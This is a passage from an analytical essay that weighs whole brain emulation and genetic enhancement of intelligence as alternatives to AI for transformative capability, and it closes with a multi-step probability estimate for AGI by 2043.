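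Six months later the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners released a connectome of a male fruit fly with about 166,700 neurons (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *See a map of the male fruit fly brain*). It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can trace signals from the brain towards the muscles. Within days, people on social media were showing virtual flies that played video games and traded cryptocurrency.

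In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of those whose code he could find don't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said that it had learned one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program was mainly responsible for the behaviour. He considers running the full loop through an intact connectome to be still a research problem. Mineault also lists what a connectome leaves out, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Modellers guess these values, borrow them from other studies or adjust them until the model behaves as expected.

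### Turing's wager

Modellers who have to guess values face a small version of an old problem, which is how to work out a system's rules from its behaviour. In 1950 Alan Turing described a short program he had written for the computer at Manchester, which took in one number and returned another. *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) recounts his bet that an investigator who saw only the numbers would need at least a thousand years to work out the program's calculations. A brain takes in tens of thousands of signals at once and processes them in far more complicated ways, so Turing thought its rules would be even harder to find.

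An investigator who could open the computer and measure the charge on its components would have far fewer possibilities to consider. Someone who copied its circuits and memory exactly could even run the program without learning what it calculated. Whole brain emulation tries to do the same with a brain.

Thwaites and colleagues accept that measuring inside the machine narrows the search and that supercomputers can test thousands of candidate equations a second. They still side with Turing, arguing that the number of candidates may exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe and that scientists have proposed few equations of any kind for abilities such as recognizing faces or understanding language.

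Their argument is stronger against a mathematical theory of the mind than against emulation. Someone building an emulation needs only accurate rules for neurons and synapses, and face recognition should follow from those rules without an equation of its own. The wiring diagram also reduces the number of neuron pairs to test. A fly brain's 140,000 neurons form almost 20 billion ordered pairs, but synapses join only about 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 million.

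That saving depends on neurons influencing each other only through synapses, and evidence from the worm suggests they don't. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how signals spread across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. Looking inside the brain therefore makes Turing's problem much smaller but doesn't remove it.

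### What wiring doesn't reveal about learning

The largest gap concerns learning. A connectome records a brain at a single moment, but synapses keep changing. Some strengthen or weaken for less than a second and others for hours, and over days or weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. The rules for these changes depend on molecules that electron microscopes mostly miss. Because imaging destroys the tissue, researchers also can't map an animal's synapses, teach it something and then map them again.

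Shiu's model avoids the problem by keeping every synapse fixed, so it can never learn that a smell means food. A human emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for a few seconds or minutes, but it could not form lasting memories. It therefore could not match transformative AI, because research requires learning from one result before planning the next experiment.

Success with flies may also be less relevant to people than it seems. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. A method that worked well enough for a fly could therefore fail for a mouse.

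Researchers could look for the rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and then examining their molecules. Each test destroys the cell, so each cell gives only one result. At roughly $100 a test, a million tests would cost $100 million. A hundred million tests might cost $5–10 billion even with savings from scale, more than the microscopes for the human scan would cost. Nobody knows how many tests would be enough, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a brain.

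The rules may have to be quite accurate. Drugs, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all affect memory and mood, so slightly wrong rules could turn an emulated person into someone else. That would defeat the purpose for anyone hoping to survive as a copy, but it matters less for a forecast of transformative capability, because a changed person who could still learn and reason would be just as useful. The greater danger for this route is that small errors build up over weeks until the emulation no longer thinks coherently. Nobody can test for that until someone builds a mammal brain model that can learn.

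### Chips for a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15–30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3–4 million FLOP per second. If human neurons need about the same, simulating all 86 billion in the brain would take 1.3–2.6 petabytes of memory and between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 16,000 to 32,000 of them. About 5,000 could do the arithmetic, even at the higher figure. This fits Zanichelli and colleagues' judgement that memory and the connections between chips, not processing speed, are the main hardware limits for emulating mammalian brains. A model that also stored how each synapse was changing might need 3–5 petabytes, or about 38,000 to 63,000 H100s. Greater biological detail could require much more computation. With neurons divided into five sections and every synapse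 updated at every step, the arithmetic might reach 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and require some 200,000 chips, although updating only the active synapses should avoid most of that arithmetic.

The world's AI chips may equal about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If they were used only for emulation, they could run between 600 and 2,500 emulations at human speed, and 1% of them could run 6 to 25. These figures are rough, partly because the H100 total measures computing power, while an emulation mainly needs memory.

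Running emulations much faster than human speed would be difficult. A detailed brain model advances in steps of about 100 microseconds of simulated time, and the chips have to exchange results after each step. At human speed, each step has to finish within 100 microseconds. If 20,000 chips shared the work, each would handle about 4.3 million neurons, and the calculations alone might take 11 microseconds per step. Five times human speed therefore looks possible, because it allows 20 microseconds per step, but ten times does not, because it allows only 10. Bostrom's example of an emulation that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person would need a different kind of hardware.

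Existing simulations are much slower than the brain. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and MRI can't show individual cells. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The run showed that a supercomputer can simulate a network of this size, but the network wasn't a copy of anyone's brain.

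By the formula for research output in the previous section, a few thousand emulations would fall far short of a tenfold increase. Suppose 2,000 copies of exceptional researchers (q = 20) ran at five times human speed. If research divides perfectly (λ = 1), they would add about 2% to the world's research output. If λ is 0.5, they would produce about 1.4 times as much as all of today's researchers.

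Emulations would also be expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, an emulation on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, about 200 times as much as a senior professional. But the technology is probably decades away, so today's chips are a poor guide to its cost. Genewein and colleagues use an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year. If that continued and memory became cheaper at the same rate, the cost would fall to $200 an hour in 13 years and below $2 in 25. That rate might not last if AI stalled, because AI companies pay for much of the progress in chips.

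### Emulation with and without AGI

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organization with a scientist who co-wrote the 2025 report, said scientists estimate that full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly are three to eight years away, or between 2029 and 2034. It put human emulation a few decades away and expected it to take up about an entire data centre. Schons also expects human emulation "likely in the next few decades" and thinks his readers could plausibly live to see it.

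The field's record is a reason for caution. Scientists have had the connectome of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but 40 years later they still can't reproduce the full behaviour of this animal, which has about 300 neurons. In 2009 Henry Markram, who directed the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, said that a human brain could be built within ten years. By 2024 the project had modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, inferring their connections from the cells' shapes. The European Commission gave €1 billion to a successor, the Human Brain Project, which had to scale back its aims after widespread criticism from scientists.

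This is partly because the worm modellers had a wiring diagram but lacked the tools to record more than a few of the neurons at work. Researchers can now record about half of those neurons at once. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so more money could also speed it up considerably. If nobody has emulated a fly by 2034, the estimate of a few decades for human brain emulation will look much too optimistic.

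If "a few decades" means two to four, human emulation would arrive between about 2046 and 2066. The surveys described earlier give median dates for human-level AI of 2042 and, on a stricter definition, roughly 2057. On those forecasts, emulation might come first but probably won't. If AGI arrives within ten years, emulation is very unlikely to come first. However, premise (4) requires only that emulation would succeed if AI research stalled, not that it would arrive before AGI.

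Whether whole brain emulation could succeed if progress towards AGI stalled depends on how much AI the work needs. Tracing neurons already relies on AI, but the necessary software exists or nearly does, and it would still be available after a stall. Predicting how neurons behave from their structure also needs machine learning, but of a narrow kind that may well keep improving. The main uncertainty is how hard it will be to work out the brain's learning rules. Many patient experiments might be enough, or the problem might be so hard that only something close to AGI could solve it.

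If AGI came first, it could speed up the analysis much more than the laboratory work. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, preparing a brain for imaging takes weeks, and a cautious team would emulate several mice before destroying a human brain. The whole process might take six months under ideal conditions, with perhaps $10 billion of equipment, but it would more likely take over a year. By then, AGI might already have transformed the world. Emulation could therefore make up for a stall in AI only if people can find the brain's learning rules without AGI's help.

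## Genetic enhancement of human intelligence

Genetic enhancement could raise human intelligence without anyone working out the brain's learning rules, because a child's brain already follows them. Researchers would only need to know which genetic variants tend to go with higher intelligence, and doctors would need a safe way to give a child more of them. If enough of these children grew up to be outstanding scientists, they might transform the world without transformative AI. The service parents can buy today raises a child's expected IQ by perhaps two to seven points. Every method that might raise it much more depends on a step nobody has yet managed in humans.

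### How a polygenic score is built

People's DNA differs at millions of places, and thousands of these differences, or variants, each affect intelligence slightly. To find them, geneticists collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of volunteers. For each variant, they calculate how much the average test result changes with each copy a person carries. According to the critical essay *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, this work involves little AI. It uses many ordinary regressions, then further regressions that shrink the estimates so that the variants predict better together.

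A new person's polygenic score is a weighted sum,

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ,

where xⱼ is the number of copies of variant *j* that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and βⱼ is the estimated effect of each copy. For example, two copies of a variant worth 0.1 IQ points and one copy of a variant worth −0.05 would together add 0.15 points. The intelligence score sold by Nucleus Genomics, a company in New York, draws on about seven million variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

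A genetic variant can predict a trait without affecting it. *Missing Heritability* imagines a racist society whose government makes all white people rich and keeps all black people poor. The variant that lets adults digest milk, which is more common in white people, would predict wealth well there, but giving it to an embryo would not make the child rich. Real data contain milder versions of this problem. Parents who carry variants associated with more schooling may also read to their children more, so a study can mistake the effect of the reading for an effect of the variants the children inherit.

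Geneticists can remove most of this error by testing how well the score predicts differences between full siblings. Siblings have the same ancestry, and chance decides which of their parents' variants each one inherits. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to do better on the test, the difference in their DNA is almost certainly the reason. Parents who select an embryo are also choosing between siblings, so their gain depends on the score's accuracy between siblings.

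The embryo-screening company Herasight has published such a test. Aporia's *a new polygenic score for intelligence* reports that the score correlated with test results at about 0.40 across families and about 0.36 between siblings, so about 90% of its predictive power remained. The company keeps its exact method secret, so outsiders can't fully check the result, but its scientists found a similar pattern with a score they built from public data.

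### The gain from the best of several embryos

In fertility treatment, doctors fertilize several eggs and usually transfer one embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a score. If the parents choose the embryo with the highest score, the child's expected gain over the couple's average embryo is

gain = 15 × Eₙ × √(R²/2).

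The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is the share of the variation in intelligence that the score explains, measured so that it also applies to differences between siblings. R² is halved because embryos from the same parents have half as much genetic variance as unrelated people. Eₙ is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve, 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. With five embryos and a score that explains 4% of the variance, the gain is 15 × 1.16 × √0.02, or about 2.5 points.

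| Share of variance explained | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 13% | 4.4 points | 5.9 points |
| 19% | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |

The formula assumes that any of the embryos could become a healthy baby, that the parents choose on this score alone, and that they resemble the people researchers tested the score on. It also assumes that the variants will matter as much in the child's lifetime as they did in the lifetimes of those people. Actual gains will usually be smaller because many transfers fail, which forces the parents to use their second or third choice, and because most parents also care about disease.

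Selecting from more embryos increases the expected IQ gain, but each additional embryo adds less. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by the co-founder of a gene-editing company, estimates a gain of about 2 IQ points with two embryos, 6 with ten, 10.5 with a hundred and 11.5 with two hundred.

### What the companies claim

In the 2019 *Cell* paper *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting among five embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points, and selecting among ten about 3. They also examined height, which is easier to predict than intelligence, in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only 7 of the families.

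Nucleus announced a new set of scores in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company claims in its white paper gains of about 5 IQ points with five embryos and 7 with ten. These are about double the 2019 estimates because, in the formula, the gain grows with the square root of the share of variance between siblings that the score explains. Nucleus puts that share at 19%, nearly five times the 4% that yields Karavani's result.

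Nucleus advertises a larger number, 14 points, which is the predicted gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Without screening, parents can expect an average embryo, so the predicted gain from choosing the highest is half that, or 7 points.

The 19% is also adjusted for random error in the intelligence test. Nucleus tested its genetic score on about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank, a British research database whose reasoning test takes only a few minutes. Such a short test has a lot of random error, so the raw results understate how well the genetic score predicts underlying ability. Herasight's correlation of 0.36 corresponds to 13% of the variance before such an adjustment and about 21% after it. The adjustment is reasonable for parents who care about ability rather than results on a short test, but it depends on an estimate of the test's random error.

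The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, objected to Nucleus's marketing a week before the new scores came out. It recommended that the company stop implying it can tell which embryo will be the smartest. According to MeteoWeb, the division reasoned that an average benefit in a large group does not prove that a test can reliably rank a real couple's four or five embryos. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus planned to appeal, and Freedom Bunker had found no ruling on the appeal by early November.

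The watchdog's criticism is compatible with a real average gain. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, which is close to what studies usually find, a score that explains 19% of the variance would identify the more intelligent of two siblings about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Parents who used the test would often choose the wrong embryo, but across thousands of families the chosen children would score several points higher on average.

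Doctors' organizations object more broadly. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic embryo screening is a "nascent and unproven technology" and clinics should not use it yet. According to MeteoWeb, the society would allow it only in supervised research, and considers selecting for height, looks or IQ to be outside reproductive medicine. Children selected as embryos for intelligence have not yet been followed into adulthood, so all the predicted gains come from studies of ordinary siblings.

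The scores also work less well for much of the world's population. According to *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, they predict best in people who resemble the volunteers in the original studies, most of whom had European ancestry. This is partly because a score mostly uses variants near the ones that have an effect, and the two may not occur together as often in other populations. In an American sample, Herasight's score kept about 66% of its effect in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans, though the East Asian figure comes from only 136 people. At 66%, a gain of 5.4 points would shrink to about 3.6.

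Genetic variants that raise test scores may also have harmful effects. MeteoWeb cites research linking selection for educational success to a higher risk of bipolar disorder. Herasight's scientists looked at 20 psychological traits in American children and found that higher scores mostly went with fewer problems. But the children were nine or ten, and bipolar disorder usually appears later.

Even without these problems, choosing among a few embryos would not come close to making research ten times faster. If it raised every child's IQ by 5.4 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would roughly triple. By the earlier formula for research output, with λ at 0.5, three times as many exceptional researchers would produce about 1.7 times as much. In practice, only a small minority of parents use fertility treatment, and one customer told CBS News that she had spent about $10,000 on the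 screening alone (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*).

### Iterated embryo selection

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described a much more powerful method in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). A laboratory would:

1. create a batch of embryos and select those with the highest scores;
2. take stem cells from the selected embryos and grow them into eggs and sperm;
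3. combine those eggs and sperm to create a new batch of embryos;
4. repeat the process until the gains are large enough, then transfer an embryo to the womb.

Each round does what a human generation would do, but it might take six months or less. Ten rounds could therefore take about five years instead of 250. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the maximum gains as follows:

| Selection | Maximum gain in IQ points |
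|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, five rounds | Under 65 |
| Best of 10, ten rounds | Under 130 |

The figures are based on a standard deviation of 7.5 points in scores among a couple's embryos. By the formula above, that corresponds to a score that explains half of the variance in intelligence. If the score explained 19%, the standard deviation would be about 4.6 points, and the gains from a single round would be about three-fifths as large. Shulman and Bostrom give only upper limits for repeated selection, because each round leaves less variation for the next.

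The unsolved step is growing healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Katsuhiko Hayashi and other Japanese researchers did this for mouse eggs in 2012 and got healthy pups. In 2023 Hayashi's team turned cells from male mice into eggs, but only 7 of 630 embryos became live pups. Human cells take much longer to develop, and researchers have mostly grown only the early precursors of eggs and sperm. In 2025 a team in Oregon reported a different method, in which it put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and made them shed about half their chromosomes. After fertilization, about 9% of the 82 eggs grew into early embryos, all with abnormal chromosomes.

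DNA carries chemical marks that determine which genes a cell uses. When the body makes an egg or a sperm, it erases most of these marks and writes new ones, with a different pattern in each sex. An embryo with the wrong marks may die or develop a serious disease. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen says the main bottleneck for all the strong genetic methods is getting a cell into the right state. Repeated rounds would make this harder, because faulty marks and new mutations could build up.

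### Chromosome selection

An embryo inherits 23 chromosomes from each parent. Selecting a whole embryo means accepting its bad chromosomes along with its good ones. Chromosome selection would avoid this by choosing chromosomes individually and assembling the best ones in a single cell.

Selecting individual chromosomes could gain much more than selecting whole embryos. For illustration, if all 46 chromosomes contribute equally to the variation among a couple's embryos and the score explains 19% of the variance, the standard deviation among embryos is 4.6 IQ points, and each chromosome's share is 4.6/√46, or about 0.68 points. Choosing the better of two versions of a chromosome gains 0.56 standard deviations, or about 0.38 points. Doing this for all 46 gains about 18 points, compared with 2.6 for choosing the better of two whole embryos. With ten versions of each chromosome, the gain would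 be about 48 points, compared with 7 for choosing the best of ten embryos.

To do this, a laboratory would have to identify the chromosomes it wants without destroying them, even though reading DNA normally destroys it, and then move dozens of them into one cell without breaking any. Nobody has produced a healthy animal this way. One advantage of the method is that chromosomes taken from natural eggs and sperm already carry the right chemical marks. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a laboratory could use these existing marks instead of learning to write them itself.

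### Editing at many sites

Gene editing changes DNA directly, so it doesn't depend on which variants the parents have. In *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), Peter Visscher and colleagues modelled the effects of editing several variants in an embryo at once. They concluded that a fairly small number of edits could greatly reduce a person's risk of conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and coronary artery disease.

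Intelligence would need far more edits, because no common variant has a large effect on it. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that 500 edits would add about 50 IQ points, an average of a tenth of a point each. It also says doctors could make perhaps five edits in an embryo, because too many editing molecules kill the cell and there is only about a day before it divides. Five edits of average effect would add half a point.

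The essay's solution is to edit stem cells instead. A laboratory could make some edits, grow copies, discard any cells with errors and repeat until the cells carried dozens or even hundreds of edits. It would then turn one of those cells into an embryo. But human stem cells lose the ability to form a complete organism when grown in a dish. In 2023 Sergiy Velychko and colleagues reported that, in several species, changing a single building block in one of the proteins used to make stem cells produced much more capable cells. Nobody has shown that human cells made this way can develop into a healthy baby.

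Editing also needs better data than selection. If a harmless marker is always inherited with a variant that affects intelligence, selecting for the marker also selects for the variant, but editing only the marker has no effect. Geneticists therefore have to determine which of many neighbouring variants has the effect, and the estimate of 50 points already assumes some success at this. That estimate comes from someone with a company to promote, though the basic point that editing avoids the diminishing returns of selection is sound.

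### Beyond the observed range

Benson-Tilsen's goal is for many people to have intelligence seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 205. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion would score that high, and only a little over 100 billion people have ever been born. Everything known about the genetics of intelligence comes from people far closer to the average.

Polygenic scores add up the variants' effects. This works well for ordinary people, most of whom carry a fairly typical number of favourable variants, but combinations that no one has carried could have smaller effects than predicted, or harmful ones. Strong selection also favours variants whose effects researchers have overestimated, so the true gain is likely to be smaller than predicted. No IQ test can measure whether someone has reached 205, because there is no one to calibrate it on.

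Animal breeding gives some reason for optimism about genetic enhancement. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, breeders have increased the weight of chickens by about 40 standard deviations, mostly by combining existing variants rather than waiting for new mutations. Modern broiler chickens are not healthy, which the essay attributes to breeders' priorities. Breeders had many short generations to notice and correct problems, whereas each such check in people would take decades. The essay recommends that the first enhanced children stay roughly within the natural range.

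Many people with very high IQs never make an important scientific discovery. Benson-Tilsen expects wisdom, creativity and persistence to be harder to enhance than intelligence. This is one reason he wants large numbers of enhanced people, since some of them would have those qualities by chance.

### Law and ventures

In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the rules of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. None expressly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has used budget laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do this. After the scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China tightened its criminal law.

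Embryo selection faces fewer restrictions. American clinics may offer it for any trait, while British clinics may test embryos only for conditions the regulator has approved. British law would also block iterated selection, because it allows clinics to use only eggs and sperm from a person's own ovaries or testes.

Governments chose these laws and could repeal them, but repeal alone would not produce an enhanced child, because the practical obstacles would remain. The laws still slow the work by discouraging investors and preventing human trials in most places. In 2025 three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

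Private investors are nevertheless funding related work. Nucleus has raised about $32 million, some of it from Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm. Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in 2025 that they would work on editing embryos. Preventive said it had raised $30 million, and its backers include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Both companies say they want to prevent disease, not raise intelligence. But Benson-Tilsen points out in his *FAQ* that the two aims need almost identical technology, so demand for healthy children will pay for most of what enhancement requires. He expects the legal obstacles to weaken once the methods prove safe. That could happen, but the nearly worldwide refusal to clone people shows that it need not.

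### Waiting for children to grow up

Once a method works, treatment and pregnancy would take about a year, and the child would need another 20 to 25 years to become a working scientist. Only the first row of this table describes an existing method, and the starting dates in the other rows are illustrative.

| Method works in | First children | First working scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 (choosing among a few embryos) | 2027 | 2047 to 2052 |
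| 2036 | 2037 | 2057 to 2062 |
| 2046 | 2047 | 2067 to 2072 |
| 2056 | 2057 | 2077 to 2082 |

The 2036 date is optimistic for a strong method. Hayashi estimated in 2025 that laboratories were about seven years from growing human eggs and sperm. If he is right, ten rounds of iterated selection would take until about 2037, and the result would still have to be tested for safety. A cautious regulator would also want to see the first few children reach school age before allowing thousands more.

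Enhanced scientists are therefore unlikely to arrive before human-level AI unless AI arrives later than the survey medians of 2042 and roughly 2057. If AI research stalled permanently, though, a method that worked by 2046 would still give enhanced scientists about three decades to work this century.

Whether they could transform the world in that time depends on their number and how productive each was. In the earlier illustration, with λ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in research required 2.5 million people, each 20 times as productive as a good researcher. Fertility clinics help to produce more than half a million babies a year worldwide. If a strong method were used for half a million children a year and one in ten became a researcher, it would take 50 years to train 2.5 million researchers. But if each were 200 times as productive, 25,000 would be enough, and a single year's births would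 supply them. Nobody knows which productivity figure is closer to the truth, because no one has ever had such abilities, and the case for this route depends mainly on the answer.

Each improvement in the method has to wait for another generation to grow up. Iterated selection would also partly avoid this delay, because several rounds would fit into a few years before anyone was born.

### Benson-Tilsen's reasons and the objections

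Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years. He doesn't see enhancement mainly as a substitute for AI. He thinks AGI would destroy most of what people value, and that nobody alive can work out how to make it safe, but that much more capable people might.

His *FAQ* gives several reasons to begin now. Hardly anyone works on genetic enhancement, so one more person makes a bigger difference there than in AI safety, where thousands already work. A pause in AI development would also be wasted unless people used the time to become better at solving the underlying problem. He also expects that success would still matter decades from now, because even a 5% chance of AGI arriving each year leaves a 13% chance that it won't have arrived in 40 years.

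Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but he doubts it would be quicker overall. Billions of living people already provide data on which genetic variants are associated with high intelligence, but a researcher with a new treatment for adult brains would have to try it on volunteers and wait perhaps a year for each result. Animal tests would be little help because nobody has a good way to measure animal intelligence. He admits he would probably switch to adult methods if they had funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

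One objection to genetic enhancement is that the children can't consent to it. Benson-Tilsen replies that doctors could also give them genes for exceptional health, but that benefit isn't consent. Another objection is that rich parents would buy the advantage first. Benson-Tilsen calls genetic enhancement the most politically contentious way to make people more intelligent, and public opposition could delay it longer than the biological problems do.

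The objection most relevant to his own goal is that enhanced people might speed up AI, as Bostrom expected. Parents who chose a child's genetic variants could not choose the child's career, and AI companies pay some of the highest salaries in science. The *FAQ* deliberately leaves this risk aside, but it suggests that enhanced people might find ways to enforce a stronger ban on AGI, or show that humanity can get AGI's promised benefits without building it. The larger effect would depend on what those people came to believe about AI, which no polygenic score predicts.

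Genetic enhancement would be a stronger route to transformative capability if it also sped up AI research. If AI had stalled because an essential idea was missing, a generation of much more capable computer scientists might find it. They would then not have to transform the world through their own research alone, and far fewer of them might be enough.

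## Whether several routes make arrival more likely

Whole brain emulation and genetic enhancement both depend on steps that nobody has yet managed, but they could still matter to a forecast. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarizes Bostrom's view that having several possible paths makes people more likely to reach superintelligence by at least one of them. This is almost certainly true, since another path can hardly lower the overall chance of success unless it takes money or talent from the others. It is harder to estimate how much the extra paths raise that chance.

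Bostrom's article in The Conversation makes the stronger claim that several paths "should get there eventually" and that nobody knows which will be first. Other routes can bring the date forward even if AI is sure to get there eventually, but they raise the probability of ever arriving only if AI might fail.

### Three routes and one formula

Suppose AI, emulation and genetic enhancement have chances p₁, p₂ and p₃ of delivering transformative capability by some date. If they are independent, so that the failure of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

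1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

Each bracket is the chance that one route fails, so their product is the chance that all three do.

Suppose AI has an 80% chance of succeeding by 2100, emulation 30% and genetic enhancement 20%. The probability that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.112, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 88.8%. The two extra routes add 8.8 percentage points.

That total is probably too high. The extra routes matter only in the 20% of cases where AI fails, so the estimate should use their chances of success in those cases. Suppose emulation has a 10% chance if AI has failed, and genetic enhancement has a 10% chance if both AI and emulation have failed. All three then fail with probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162, and the total drops to 83.8%. The extra routes now add 3.8 points, less than half as much as before.

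Emulation could still have a 30% chance overall if it succeeded in 35% of the cases where AI succeeds and 10% of the cases where AI fails, since 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30. This is plausible because advanced AI could help neuroscientists work out the brain's learning rules. But an emulation built with the help of transformative AI would not make a transformation more likely, because AI would already be transforming the world.

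In general, the extra routes add

(1 − p₁) × r,

where r is the chance that at least one of them succeeds given that AI has failed. In the independent version of the example r is 44%, and in the other it is 19%.

### Why routes fail together

The value of r depends on why AI fails. Some causes would affect only AI, while others would damage everything that depends on science and industry.

| Why AI fails | Whole brain emulation | Genetic enhancement |
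|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is harder to build than researchers thought | Untouched if AI lacks a design idea; hurt if the brain itself is more complicated than expected | Untouched: a child's brain already works |
| Chips, power or money run out | Hurt: one emulation might need tens of thousands of chips | Untouched: it needs little computing power |
| Governments ban human-level AI | Hurt: the ban would probably cover emulations | Helped if money and talent move to it; hurt if the ban extends to it |
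| Civilization collapses | Hurt | Hurt |

Brain emulation can avoid the need for a missing design idea, but not everything else that might make intelligence hard to build. If intelligence depends on molecular details inside each neuron, an emulation would have to include those details and would need more computing power to run.

A ban on AI could help or hinder genetic enhancement. Some funding might move from AI to genetics, but a public that supported the ban might also turn against enhanced children.

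The illustrative 3.8 points could be the sum of gains across four causes of failure. Suppose the difficulty of intelligence accounts for 10 of the 20 points assigned to the chance that AI fails, and another route succeeds in a fifth of those cases, which adds 2 points. A shortage of inputs accounts for 4 points, and another route succeeds in a quarter of those cases, which adds 1. A ban accounts for another 4, and another route succeeds in a fifth of those cases, which adds 0.8. Collapse accounts for the last 2 and adds nothing. A forecaster who thought only collapse could stop AI would therefore add nothing for the other routes, however promising they looked in the laboratory.

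Work on emulation or genetic enhancement might also revive AI research. A forecaster can include those cases in AI's chance or in r, but not both.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Listing several routes to a goal makes success look likely because only one has to work, while listing the steps along a route makes it look unlikely because every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has a 67% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all three succeed is only 30%.

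Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied this reasoning to AI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They used the contest's definition of transformative AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They stressed that this requires much more than massive progress in AI, and that neither an expensive superhuman AGI nor a cheap but uneven one would qualify. They divided the path into ten steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, given success at the earlier ones.

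| Step | Chance | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Large advances, but no agreement that AGI exists |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | Works best where a computer can check the answers |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Cost of a fixed task is falling quickly |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | Driverless taxis in some cities, no general household robots |
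| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Fast growth, with power a likely constraint |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Short pauses and voluntary rules |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | An 11-day training pause at OpenAI |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | No war over Taiwan |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% | No such interruption |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | No such interruption |

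The product of the ten numbers is 0.4%. The five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%, and the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is about 38%. A reader who thought the technology was certain by 2043 but accepted the derailment figures would therefore put the total at about 38%.

The estimate for running costs now looks the most outdated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that software and hardware together would have to become about 100,000 times more cost-efficient. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, a 100,000-fold improvement would take a little over eight years, so it would come in the early 2030s if that pace held from 2023. But nobody knows how much computing every human job would take, so the 100,000-fold figure may be wrong too. Raising the probability for running costs from 16% to 80%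 would raise the product of all the probabilities only to 2%.

Their doubts about physical work have held up better, as the limits of driverless taxis show. Expert opinion has shifted without settling the matter. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism in 2025, followed by a sudden change in early 2026, when many experts predicted an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But the forecasting group AI Futures said in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its own timelines had become only slightly shorter. The paper's forecast has 17 years left and hasn't failed, but several of its technical steps now look more likely than they did in 2023.

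### The objection to multiplying steps

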